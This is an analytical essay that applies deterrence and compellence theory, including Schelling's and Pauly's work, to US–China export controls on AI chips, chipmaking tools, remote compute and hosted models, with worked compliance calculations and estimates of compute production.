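# Deterrence and compellence in state competition over AI chips, models and training capacity

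## Deterrence, compellence and denial, and what states can withhold

Deterrence means threatening harm to stop another state from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence means threatening harm, or beginning to inflict it, to make another state do, stop or undo something. Strategists developed both ideas around armies, blockades and nuclear weapons. They now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers of the most capable AI models depend on inputs that few firms in few countries can supply: advanced chips, the machines that make those chips, and the large data centres that house them. These inputs provide compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.

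The United States and its allies hold most of the AI chips, models and training capacity that states can withhold. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted what China may buy, and since 2023 Beijing has built up its own licensing controls on raw materials, most recently on rare earths, metals that defence, car and chip manufacturers need. Other governments buy from one side or both, and risk being cut off by a supplier. Some strategists also propose threatening the data centres where rivals train their models.

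A refused export licence looks much the same from outside whatever the reason. The government may want to prevent some future act, extract a concession, or just keep the chips out of a rival's hands. In the last case, the rival could do nothing to get the chips, so the refusal is not a threat in the ordinary sense.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. He explains it with two cars. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, because he need do nothing more and the other driver decides whether to crash. Making a parked car move by driving at it is harder, because the driver must be going too fast to stop, so that only the other can prevent the collision. The side that deters can set up its threat and wait, indefinitely if the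 threat works, while the side that compels usually has to act first.

A compellent threat also needs a deadline. "Cross this line and we shoot" requires no date, but a state told to withdraw can always promise to do so tomorrow. Schelling adds that the deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The demand also needs an end point, because "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stay where you are" is clear enough.

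A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because the state making it doesn't have to carry it out if it works. Compellent pressure often has to continue until the target gives way, so the state applying it must be able to bear the effects for that long. In trade, a seller who stops selling loses money from the first day, and even delays can lose sales. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 54 percent said that slow export licensing had cost them business.

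Yielding to compellence is also harder to hide than yielding to deterrence. A deterred government can say it never meant to act. China did not have to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island held by its rivals on Taiwan, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Schelling concludes that pressure can defeat itself, because it makes the target want to comply more while also making compliance more humiliating. A private or vague demand reduces the humiliation, but it may leave the target unsure what would satisfy the other side.

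Any threat, deterrent or compellent, depends on credibility and assurance. Credibility is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Assurance is the target's confidence that complying will end the pressure or prevent it. Schelling insists on both, because a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. The target then weighs the two against what it would lose by complying. Under deterrence, each day that nothing happens confirms the assurance, but under compellence the target has to trust that its first concession will not bring a second demand. This is a serious problem for export licensing, because a government that withholds chips can keep withholding them after the target has complied.

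A threat that a government calls deterrence can be closer to compellence. Schelling notes that deterring someone from continuing what he is already doing is much like compelling him, because the target has to change course and someone has to set a deadline. A warning against a large AI training programme would be deterrence before the programme starts, but once it is running, the same warning is closer to compellence and has the same difficulties.

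Schelling gives one case in which cutting off supplies quickly compelled a state to back down. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley, a border area in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and France said it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew, and it withdrew. Schelling likes such pressure because it builds up slowly and never presents the target with a single moment that demands a violent response. But this case was easy because the French army depended completely on American supplies and Truman made one demand, which anyone could check. Leverage properly means the harm a state can do, as the United States could here, by withholding something that the other cannot soon replace.

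### Punishment, denial, and denial without a demand

A state can deter by punishment, threatening to harm the other side after it acts, or by denial, persuading the other side that the attempt would fail or be very hard to carry out. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) describes the military version of denial, in which the defender keeps enough force at or near the likely point of attack to hurt an invader in the act of defending. A tripwire force is a small unit meant to trigger retaliation from elsewhere, so it belongs with punishment.

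Deterrence and compellence work by influencing the opponent's decision, but denial without a demand does not need to influence it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes taking what one wants from making someone hand it over. The first kind of force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, while coercion needs a victim who has something to lose and can avoid losing it by accommodating the other side. Withholding chips with no condition attached resembles the first kind, because if it succeeds, the target goes without chips whatever it decides.

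A heavy fine for chip smuggling is deterrence by punishment. Tracking good enough that a smuggled chip would soon be found and made useless is deterrence by denial, because it leaves little point in trying. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require stronger tracking and safeguards, though it is unclear how far these would disable a stolen chip. Refusing to sell chips to China on any terms is plain denial. From here on, "denial" alone means this kind of refusal.

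A policy of denial succeeds if the rival lacks the compute, so smuggling or domestic substitutes defeat it. A threat succeeds if the rival behaves differently, even if it ends up with more chips. The two approaches also conflict, because a government that offers to lift its controls in exchange for something has accepted that the rival may get the chips, while one that will never lift them cannot offer relief in return for compliance. In the American debate, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) distinguishes a strategy of control, which keeps advanced AI within a small group of allies, from a strategy of leverage, which uses exports to obtain concessions.

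Chinese military writing covers both deterrence and compellence with one term, *weishe*, which translators usually render as "deterrence". Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, quotes writers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who say it can stop the other party from doing something or force it to do something, in both cases with the aim of submission. Cheng likewise contrasts Schelling's separation of the two ideas with a Chinese term that embodies both. An American statement about "deterring" China may therefore sound to a Chinese strategist like a demand, and a Chinese text about *weishe* may contain a demand that is lost in the English translation. The term is centred on military power, however, so it would be a stretch to read every Chinese export control as *weishe*. Rice finds that PLA writers expect economic and technological power mainly to shape the situation and amplify military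 pressure, although the newer idea of "integrated *weishe*" gives non-military means a more active part.

### What states can withhold

Five levers matter in the competition over AI. Most depend on a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one state or a few firms control and others cannot easily bypass.

The first thing a state can withhold is finished chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, attributes 96 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to US firms: 67 percent to Nvidia, 18 to Google and 11 to Amazon. The count appears to go by who designed the chips, which matters here because an American designer is subject to American export law wherever its chips end up. China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Under an embargo, a buyer can keep using the chips it already has. The embargo begins to hurt when the buyer wants to expand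 or to train a larger model, and the buyer falls further behind with each new generation of chips it cannot buy.

Chipmaking tools and design software are one step further back in the supply chain. Five companies dominate the tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. By American Action Forum's figures for 2024, the United States accounts for 41 percent of the value added in this market, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each. To restrict sales, Washington therefore needs its partners' cooperation or a way to bind them. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with certain American technology. It used this approach to assert authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

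Withholding chipmaking machines takes the longest to have an effect, because a factory keeps the ones it has installed. It loses output over the following years, as those machines wear out and better ones never arrive. Withholding design software, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits, could in principle hurt sooner, because chip designers use it every day. The only real trial was too short to show whether it does. Washington restricted sales of the software to China in 2025 and lifted the curbs a few weeks later. CSIS writes that by then Beijing had shifted funding to Chinese software firms, and that the effort remained urgent after the curbs ended.

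A company that cannot import chips can still rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, without receiving any hardware. The data centre's operator, often in a third country, controls that access. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. Its rule of 16 November 2026 makes a large exception to that position. An operator could close a customer's account in a day, but legal restrictions can take longer to apply. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition for existing arrangements. This is still faster than a ban on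 tools, and a customer who loses access has no chips to fall back on.

A state can cut off access to hosted models even faster, because the developer runs them on servers it controls and can disable them for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with two models after a US order in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a producing state can withdraw access within days, without notice and without regard to alliances. They call the danger to national cyber defence prospective, however, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A state cannot withdraw open-weight models this way, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them.

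The last lever is to attack a rival's training capacity rather than withhold anything. A state would damage or disable the data centre in which the rival trains its models, by sabotage, hacking or bombing. It would not need a place in the supply chain, only the means to reach the target, and the harm would be immediate and last until the rival rebuilt. Such an attack can serve any of the purposes above. Threatening to strike if a rival begins a certain project is deterrence, threatening to strike unless it stops is compellence, and striking without warning is denial by force. Host governments have a gentler option, which is to seize data centres on their soil. Winter-Levy reports a worry among those who favour strict control that a Gulf state could do this to American data centres, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

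These differences in speed matter because, as Schelling argued, a compellent threat needs a deadline. A ban on chipmaking tools does its harm too slowly to be much use in backing a demand with a deadline, so it is better suited to denial. Cutting off a hosted model could back such a demand, but mainly against states that rely on American models. China, the state Washington most wants to influence, has capable models of its own.

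### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of high-performance computing chips, advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. It acted alone rather than wait for allies to agree. According to CSIS, officials presented the controls strictly as a matter of national security, meant to slow China's military modernisation and its progress in supercomputing. The controls were denial as defined above, because officials did not offer to lift them in return for concessions on trade, Taiwan or anything else.

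Two things blur the line between denial and coercion. CSIS notes that governments had traditionally adjusted export controls when an adversary's behaviour changed, so the controls were always weakly conditional, even though nobody treated them as bargaining chips. Beijing also saw the 2022 controls as economic coercion aimed at its technological rise. It had some reason to think about what might come next, since Washington had shown it could restrict chips, tools and foreign-made goods, and the controls grew. From 2019 to 2022, BIS added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms subject to special licensing. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for getting around controls on Russia. A policy of denial can therefore carry an unspoken threat, because it shows the target how much else the supplier could cut off.

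The 2025 curbs on design software came from the same office, but their purpose was compellence. CSIS calls them bargaining chips, and Washington lifted them when China agreed to license exports of rare earths.

The list below takes the China controls up to 2025 from CSIS and the dates of the AI Diffusion Rule from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
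- 2023 and 2024: BIS refines and expands these controls.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, a control on the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced models.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
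- Mid-2025: BIS restricts sales of chip-design software to China, then lifts the curbs under a deal reached in June.
- September 2025: BIS extends its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies (the "affiliates" rule), which Washington soon suspends for a year.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department requires Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.
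- 16 November 2026: BIS files its rule on remote access, in force from 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

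## When a threat to withhold brings compliance

A short calculation shows how credibility and assurance combine with the cost of giving in. Suppose a supplier tells a buyer to meet some demand or lose its chips. Meeting the demand would cost the buyer D, and losing the chips would cost it H. The buyer thinks the supplier will cut it off with probability p if it refuses, and with probability q even if it complies. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × H. Complying costs D for certain, plus q × H for the chance of losing the chips anyway. The buyer does better to comply when

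D < (p − q) × H

Let H be 100 and D be 40, in whatever units the buyer uses to compare its losses. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.1, the right side is 60 and the buyer complies. If q rises to 0.5 because the buyer comes to suspect that the supplier will find another reason to cut it off, the right side drops to 20 and the buyer refuses. The demand is the same and the threat is as believable as before, but the threat fails because the buyer expects to suffer much of the harm even if it complies.

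In this example, a supplier gains little by answering refusal with a stronger threat. With q at 0.5, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 brings the right side only to 40, which leaves the buyer indifferent between complying and refusing. Doubling the harm to 200 with p at 0.7 also gives 40. Lowering q to 0.25, with p at 0.7 and the harm at 100, gives 45, which is enough to bring compliance. If q equals p, as in plain denial, the right side is zero and no amount of harm will bring compliance.

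The same condition applies to a buyer that the supplier has already cut off, except that p and q are then the chances that the embargo continues. Here p is usually high, because a government only has to leave its rules in place, so most of the uncertainty is about q.

The condition simplifies a good deal by treating each government as a single decision-maker facing one demand and by taking H as fixed, although a buyer that builds or finds substitutes will lower H over time. *Foundations of Economic Statecraft* lists several things on which success depends, including how easily the target can replace the restricted good and whether allies go along. Both determine H. It is harder to explain why q is often high and why D is often larger than it looks.

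### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that steps that make a government's threat more believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. A stronger state can carry out its threats more easily, but less stops it from punishing a target that has already given in. It could reassure the target by giving up the means of punishment, but then it would have no threat left. American governments have focused mostly on threats. In the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, Pauly counts on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

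A target can have good reasons to expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may be using the talks as cover, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after deciding on war. Or it may want to make an example of the target. In 1975 Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes on Cambodia even after the crew of a seized American ship, the *Mayaguez*, was free, because he wanted other governments to take note.

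Sincere coercers also have trouble, often because they want several things at once. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw no point in making concessions on their nuclear weapons programme, because the sanctions that hurt them also punished apartheid and would have stayed in place. A new dispute can also keep a penalty in place after a state complies. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran released them, as the deal required, and the money moved to Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

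Pauly recommends separating the demands, so that each has its own punishment and a partial concession brings partial relief. Separation lowers q but also puts less harm behind each demand, so it works only if the total harm is large enough to divide. Suppose the buyer would lose 40 by complying with the first demand, and the supplier puts 75 of the 100 behind it. If q for that part falls to 0.1, the right side of the compliance condition is 45 and the buyer complies. If the supplier puts only 60 behind the demand, the right side is 36 and the buyer refuses.

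American controls look entangled in this sense, because Washington has restricted Chinese buyers over both military modernisation and trade with Russia. If China conceded on one, Washington could still withhold chips over the other.

A coercer can also lose control of the decision to lift a punishment. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's ability to lift certain sanctions on Russia, which made it harder to offer their removal in a deal. China could have similar doubts about a president's offer to relax chip controls, because Congress could write the controls into law and a later president could restore them. Pauly calls actors who might punish the target despite a deal "spoilers", and advises coercers to show that they can stop them.

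His last mechanism concerns what a concession reveals. In the 1990s, Iraq tended to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew about its past weapons programmes, because admitting more could bring more punishment. A government that had to account for smuggled AI chips would face much the same problem, since an honest answer would show the supplier the gaps in its controls, which it might then tighten. The coercer can remedy this by showing in advance how much it knows. The United States and Britain did this with Libya by sharing intelligence from inside the A. Q. Khan network, a black market in nuclear technology. Libya agreed to give up its programme in 2003.

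Pauly supports the theory with four nuclear cases, of which Iraq is the clearest. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show him telling advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In terms of the compliance condition, he had concluded that q was about equal to p. The Libyan case is more awkward because it also gives other governments a reason to distrust assurances. Assurances helped to close the deal with Libya, but eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow Qaddafi.

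Iran in 2003 fits less well, because it scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon after the invasion of Iraq although nobody had tried to reassure it. The condition allows for this, because when H is the fall of the regime, even a small gap between p and q can be enough. But Iran's concession was only partial, and the programme moved underground and into work that was easier to deny. Losing AI chips would rarely threaten a government's survival, so a supplier is less able to make up for a weak assurance with a frightening threat.

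### Measuring the two beliefs

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro used a survey experiment to measure the two beliefs separately. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 American respondents a scenario set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused the demand, which corresponds to p, and if it accepted, which corresponds to q.

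Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.2. On balance it made respondents less willing to resist, though by less than a theory based on threats alone would predict. A record of keeping agreements raised the credibility of the assurance by about a third of a point, had no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

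The result for strength may depend on how likely respondents already thought it was that the threat would be carried out. The median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat more credible. Cebul and colleagues point out that if a target already expects punishment, extra strength may add little to the threat while still damaging the assurance. This probably applies to US threats to withhold chips, since the United States has cut off Chinese buyers before.

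Members of the public acting as advisers are a weak substitute for officials in Beijing, and a dispute over islands differs from one over export licences. The experiment still suggests that the assurance dilemma is narrower than Pauly's general statement of it. Strength raised one of the two beliefs and lowered the other, but past restraint improved one without changing the other. A chip supplier's record of restraint would consist of licences that stayed in force after the buyer had met its side of a bargain.

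The results of *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* call into question theories about assurances, reputation and costly signals. The paper draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue the compellent military mobilisations and verbal threats of American presidents since 1970.

### What a concession costs later

So far D has been a fixed number, but what a state loses by conceding depends partly on how the concession affects the next dispute. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, following James Fearon and Robert Powell, who model war as a failure of bargaining. As Cebul and colleagues summarise their work, the problem arises when a deal would shift the balance of power so much that nobody can enforce it. The side that gains power no longer has a reason to keep terms it accepted when it was weaker, and the other side, expecting this, refuses the deal.

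When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications. Hawaii is a closer parallel to the chip trade. It signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American importers. When the agreement was up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Pauly gives both as examples of the commitment problem, which concerns what will happen after the balance of power has shifted. He separates this from assurance, which concerns whether the present punishment will stop.

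The commitment problem raises D in the compliance condition. Suppose the buyer loses 40 today by meeting a demand, and expects to lose another 30 in the next round because complying weakens it. D is then 70. Even with p at 0.7 and q at 0.1, the right side of the condition is only 60, so the buyer refuses. It may be right to refuse even if it believes both the threat and the assurance.

Compute is especially hard to concede because a state that shuts a large data centre or stops a training run loses capability that might help it resist a later demand. It also falls further behind if its rival keeps training. Licensing exports of rare earths is easier to concede, because a state that starts issuing licences can stop again. A threat to withhold chips should therefore work better when it demands a concession the target can later reverse.

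The problem affects the supplier as well. It cannot easily recover chips it has delivered, so keeping its promise reduces its leverage in the next round. A buyer that understands this has reason to raise its estimate of q. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list how to make non-aggression credible, or how to share the benefits of AI, among the questions researchers must still answer for rivals to move from mutual threats of sabotage to an agreement.

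In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner found a related pattern in economic coercion. A government that expects future conflict with another is quicker to impose sanctions on it, since it worries less about its own losses if its rival loses more. But the rival concedes less, because it expects any concession to be used against it later. Governments are more hesitant to coerce allies, but win larger concessions when they do. If Drezner is right, Washington will threaten China more readily than it threatens its partners, but will win smaller concessions from China.

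### Why strong states often fail

States usually issue compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes these failures to the weak state's concern for its reputation. Giving in once may make it look like an easy target, so it resists to discourage later demands. This loss of reputation is part of D in the compliance condition, and the challenger can offset it by asking for less or offering a side payment. If D is 40 and q is 0.5, for example, a payment worth 25 reduces the net loss from complying to 15. That is below the 20 on the right side of the condition, so the buyer complies even though its trust has not improved.

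Pauly objects that bribes don't address the sources of suspicion. Going by the arithmetic, this seems to depend on the bribe. A payment the buyer receives at once and keeps lowers D. A promise of future chip sales is worth less, because the supplier could withdraw it as easily as the relief it has already promised.

Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler account of why weak states resist. A target may expect further demands whether or not it resists, in which case it gains nothing by giving way and might as well keep what it has for now. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a side payment can compensate a target for a lost reputation, but only restraint by the coercer will persuade it that the demands will end.

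Strong states may also fail because they ask for too much. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adapts the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. In his version, the target already owns the thing in dispute. Rejecting a demand leads to a war that harms both sides, and the winner takes everything. The coercer does not know how determined the target is.

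Suppose the disputed thing is worth 100 and the coercer has a 60 percent chance of winning it in a war. War would do the target either 5 or 25 worth of harm, and the coercer thinks the two equally likely. A target that would suffer 5 expects 35 from a war, which is its 40 percent chance of keeping the 100, less 5, so it will give up as much as 65 to avoid one. A target that would suffer 25 expects 15 and will give up as much as 85. The coercer can ask for 65 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 85 with an even chance of getting it or going to war. If war would do the coercer 30 worth of harm, the larger demand is worth 57.5 on average, so it does better to ask for 65. If war would do it only 5 worth of harm, the larger demand is worth 70, so it asks for 85 and is refused half the time. In this example, the coercer that would suffer less from war is therefore more likely to be refused.

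Sechser concludes that military power encourages riskier demands, and that coercion succeeds more often against targets that seem determined, because coercers ask them for less. His main illustration is the Soviet demand for Finnish territory in 1939. Stalin thought the Finns would not dare refuse and barely moved from his opening position, although he had several chances to accept counteroffers. In the war that followed, the Soviet Union won more land than it had first demanded but lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers.

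The same reasoning should apply to chips, with lost sales in place of the losses of war. A supplier that loses little by stopping sales is tempted to ask for more than the buyer will give. Cebul and colleagues report that some scholars instead see the problem as one of credibility, arguing that a threat a powerful state can carry out with little harm to itself is a poor signal of its determination. This argument is less persuasive for chip controls than for military threats, since Washington has already imposed such controls repeatedly.

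### How often threats have worked

Historical success rates vary widely with how researchers count. In his book, Pauly gives three figures for American threats, 18, 29 and 31 percent, and reports that stronger states achieve their compellent aims 36 percent of the time.

In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known count of economic sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged about a third of cases since 1914 to be successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got the result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They called a case a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

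Robert Pape re-examined this record in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). Hufbauer and his co-authors had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted five, a success rate of about 4 percent. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force, found no evidence of the demanded concession in eight, excluded six that were not economic sanctions by his definition, and judged three indeterminate. The counts differ largely because Hufbauer and his co-authors counted sanctions as successful if they contributed to a result, while Pape asked whether they could produce one without force.

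Both counts mainly cover sanctions that governments actually imposed. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, by T. Clifton Morgan and colleagues, has 1,412 episodes from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats never carried out. Many attempts at economic coercion end with the threat, and in those cases the target tends to concede significantly more than it does after sanctions begin.

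*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way and backed the demand with a threat of force. It excludes threats against rebel groups, threats made during a war and cases in which the challenger had already seized what it wanted. It also excludes Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning that American forces should not enter North Korea, because they had not yet done so. It includes threats that may have been insincere, because insincerity is often clear only afterwards. Sechser finds that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, so Schelling's rule that they need one is better read as advice than as a description of what governments do.

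The evidence on threats and imposed sanctions points to a selection effect, in which the most effective threats leave the least evidence because nobody has to carry them out. The compliance condition can reproduce this effect. Suppose ten buyers would lose 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 by meeting the demand. With H at 100, p at 0.7 and q at 0.1, the five that would lose 50 or less give in to the threat, and the other five refuse. The supplier cuts those five off, and one later gives way. A researcher who counts only imposed cutoffs finds one success in five, although the threat and the cutoff together moved six buyers out of ten. Neither count would include buyers that foresaw the threat and acted early to avoid it.

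Selection can also raise the recorded success rate. A government that expects to fail may never issue the threat, and Sechser's coercers ask for less when they face a determined opponent. Because the published figures cover only the disputes governments chose to have and the demands they chose to make, they do not necessarily understate what threats can do.

These rates are a poor guide to AI chips. Sechser's data concern threats of force. The sanctions data cover economic pressure, but across many kinds of goods, demands and targets, and a typical case is weak evidence about China, which can retaliate by withholding materials the United States needs. A supplier that expects retaliation may hesitate to act, which lowers p. A cutoff of AI chips also does most of its harm later, when the buyer wants to expand.

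The success rate for coercion also depends on what researchers count, so choosing a base rate of a third or of 4 percent is mostly choosing a definition. The controls of October 2022 were denial, so they don't belong in a success rate for coercion. The software curbs of 2025 do belong in one, but they are a single case. A Chinese concession on rare earths would count as a success in one dataset and might not in another, depending on how much credit the researcher gave to the curbs.

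### A game model of the chip controls

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models the chip dispute as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before choosing its own. The United States leads by deciding how strict its export controls should be, and China follows. The United States can work out how China would respond to each level of strictness, so it picks the level that leads to the best outcome for itself.

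In the model, strictness is a continuous variable, so Washington can tighten or loosen controls by degrees. This suits export controls, which BIS has revised many times. The article also covers allies, drawing on a theory of alliances between unequal partners. The United States needs enough influence to reward allies that join the controls and punish those that don't, but if it has too much, it may trap them in a policy that damages their own interests.

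The article finds that the United States can use its current lead in semiconductors to force China into difficult trade-offs. It says the United States aims to deny China advanced chips and expertise, and it calls the American posture offensive because Washington now seeks to impose heavy losses.

This result is about pressure and doesn't show that China would comply with a demand. In a basic Stackelberg game, the leader, here Washington, commits before the follower, China, moves, so China has no reason to doubt that the controls are real. But China also has nothing to gain by conceding, because Washington does not move again. China can adapt, for instance by spending more on its own chip industry, but it cannot get the controls lifted. A model of bargaining would need a later stage in which Washington sees what China has done and decides whether to relax the controls. China's response would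 then depend on what it expected Washington to decide.

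## The view that chip controls should deny and not be bargained with

People who favour denial want China to have much less compute than the United States for as long as possible. They accept that denial gives China no reason to concede anything, because they are not seeking concessions, and they think trading the controls away would defeat their purpose.

President Biden's national security adviser set out the policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a few weeks before the first chip controls. He rejected the older "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, and said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

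A fixed limit on the chips China may buy lets the gap with the best American chips widen every year, while a sliding limit rises as American chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip that matched the best in 2020 would be about one-eleventh as fast as the best in 2025. The paper puts the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times and calculates that looser rules could cut it to 3.54 times.

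Sullivan also described export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries", which sounds more like punishment than denial. His example was Russia, which had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He used this to show what Russia could no longer build, and did not claim that the controls had changed Russian policy.

This camp values compute so highly because it sees compute as the one input in which the United States is far ahead. McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He notes that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country whose supply grows more slowly can train fewer such models, run fewer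 experiments and serve fewer users. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) calls compute China's principal chokepoint in the AI race.

The military argument starts from what the People's Liberation Army is trying to buy. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of the army's procurement documents. They include requests for drone swarms, systems that identify targets and software to help commanders make decisions. They often also request American-designed chips to run these systems. Bresnick concedes that some of these uses, especially computer vision, do not need advanced chips. Many requests are also for small sums, and a request does not mean the army has a working weapon. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a critique of the controls,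 sees no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. The military benefit of denial is therefore harder to establish than the gap in compute.

### Quality times quantity

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire compares countries' computing power by multiplying the quality of their chips by the quantity. Both matter because a developer can link many weaker chips to do the work of fewer strong ones. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that performs half as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents.

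Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, published the newest detailed comparison in September 2026. The table gives its median estimates for 2026, with the value per chip calculated from its totals.

| | Chips produced in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 (two versions) | 1.07 million | 0.5 | 0.54 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.43 million | 0.8 | 0.34 million |
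| Huawei, all | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia, all | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful. Nvidia therefore produces about 26 times as much total computing power, which Somala and Bye (2026) round to 25 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

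Other estimates are mostly lower. McGuire expected Huawei to produce under 3 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 if it made a million chips, and about 4 percent if it made two million. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is midway between his scenarios. Feith cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of all American production. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, puts American production in 2026 at 21 to 49 times China's, depending on the numerical precision used to rate the chips, which would put China at 2 to 5 percent of the American total. Bresnick's figure of less than 1 percent understates Huawei's total output because he counts only the 750,000 chips of its newest type.

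These figures are based on published specifications, which probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. On paper the Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's processing power, but DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, found that it performed only 60 percent as well.

American controls hold down both factors in the product. They keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, which limits how many transistors Huawei's manufacturer can fit on a chip. They also restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

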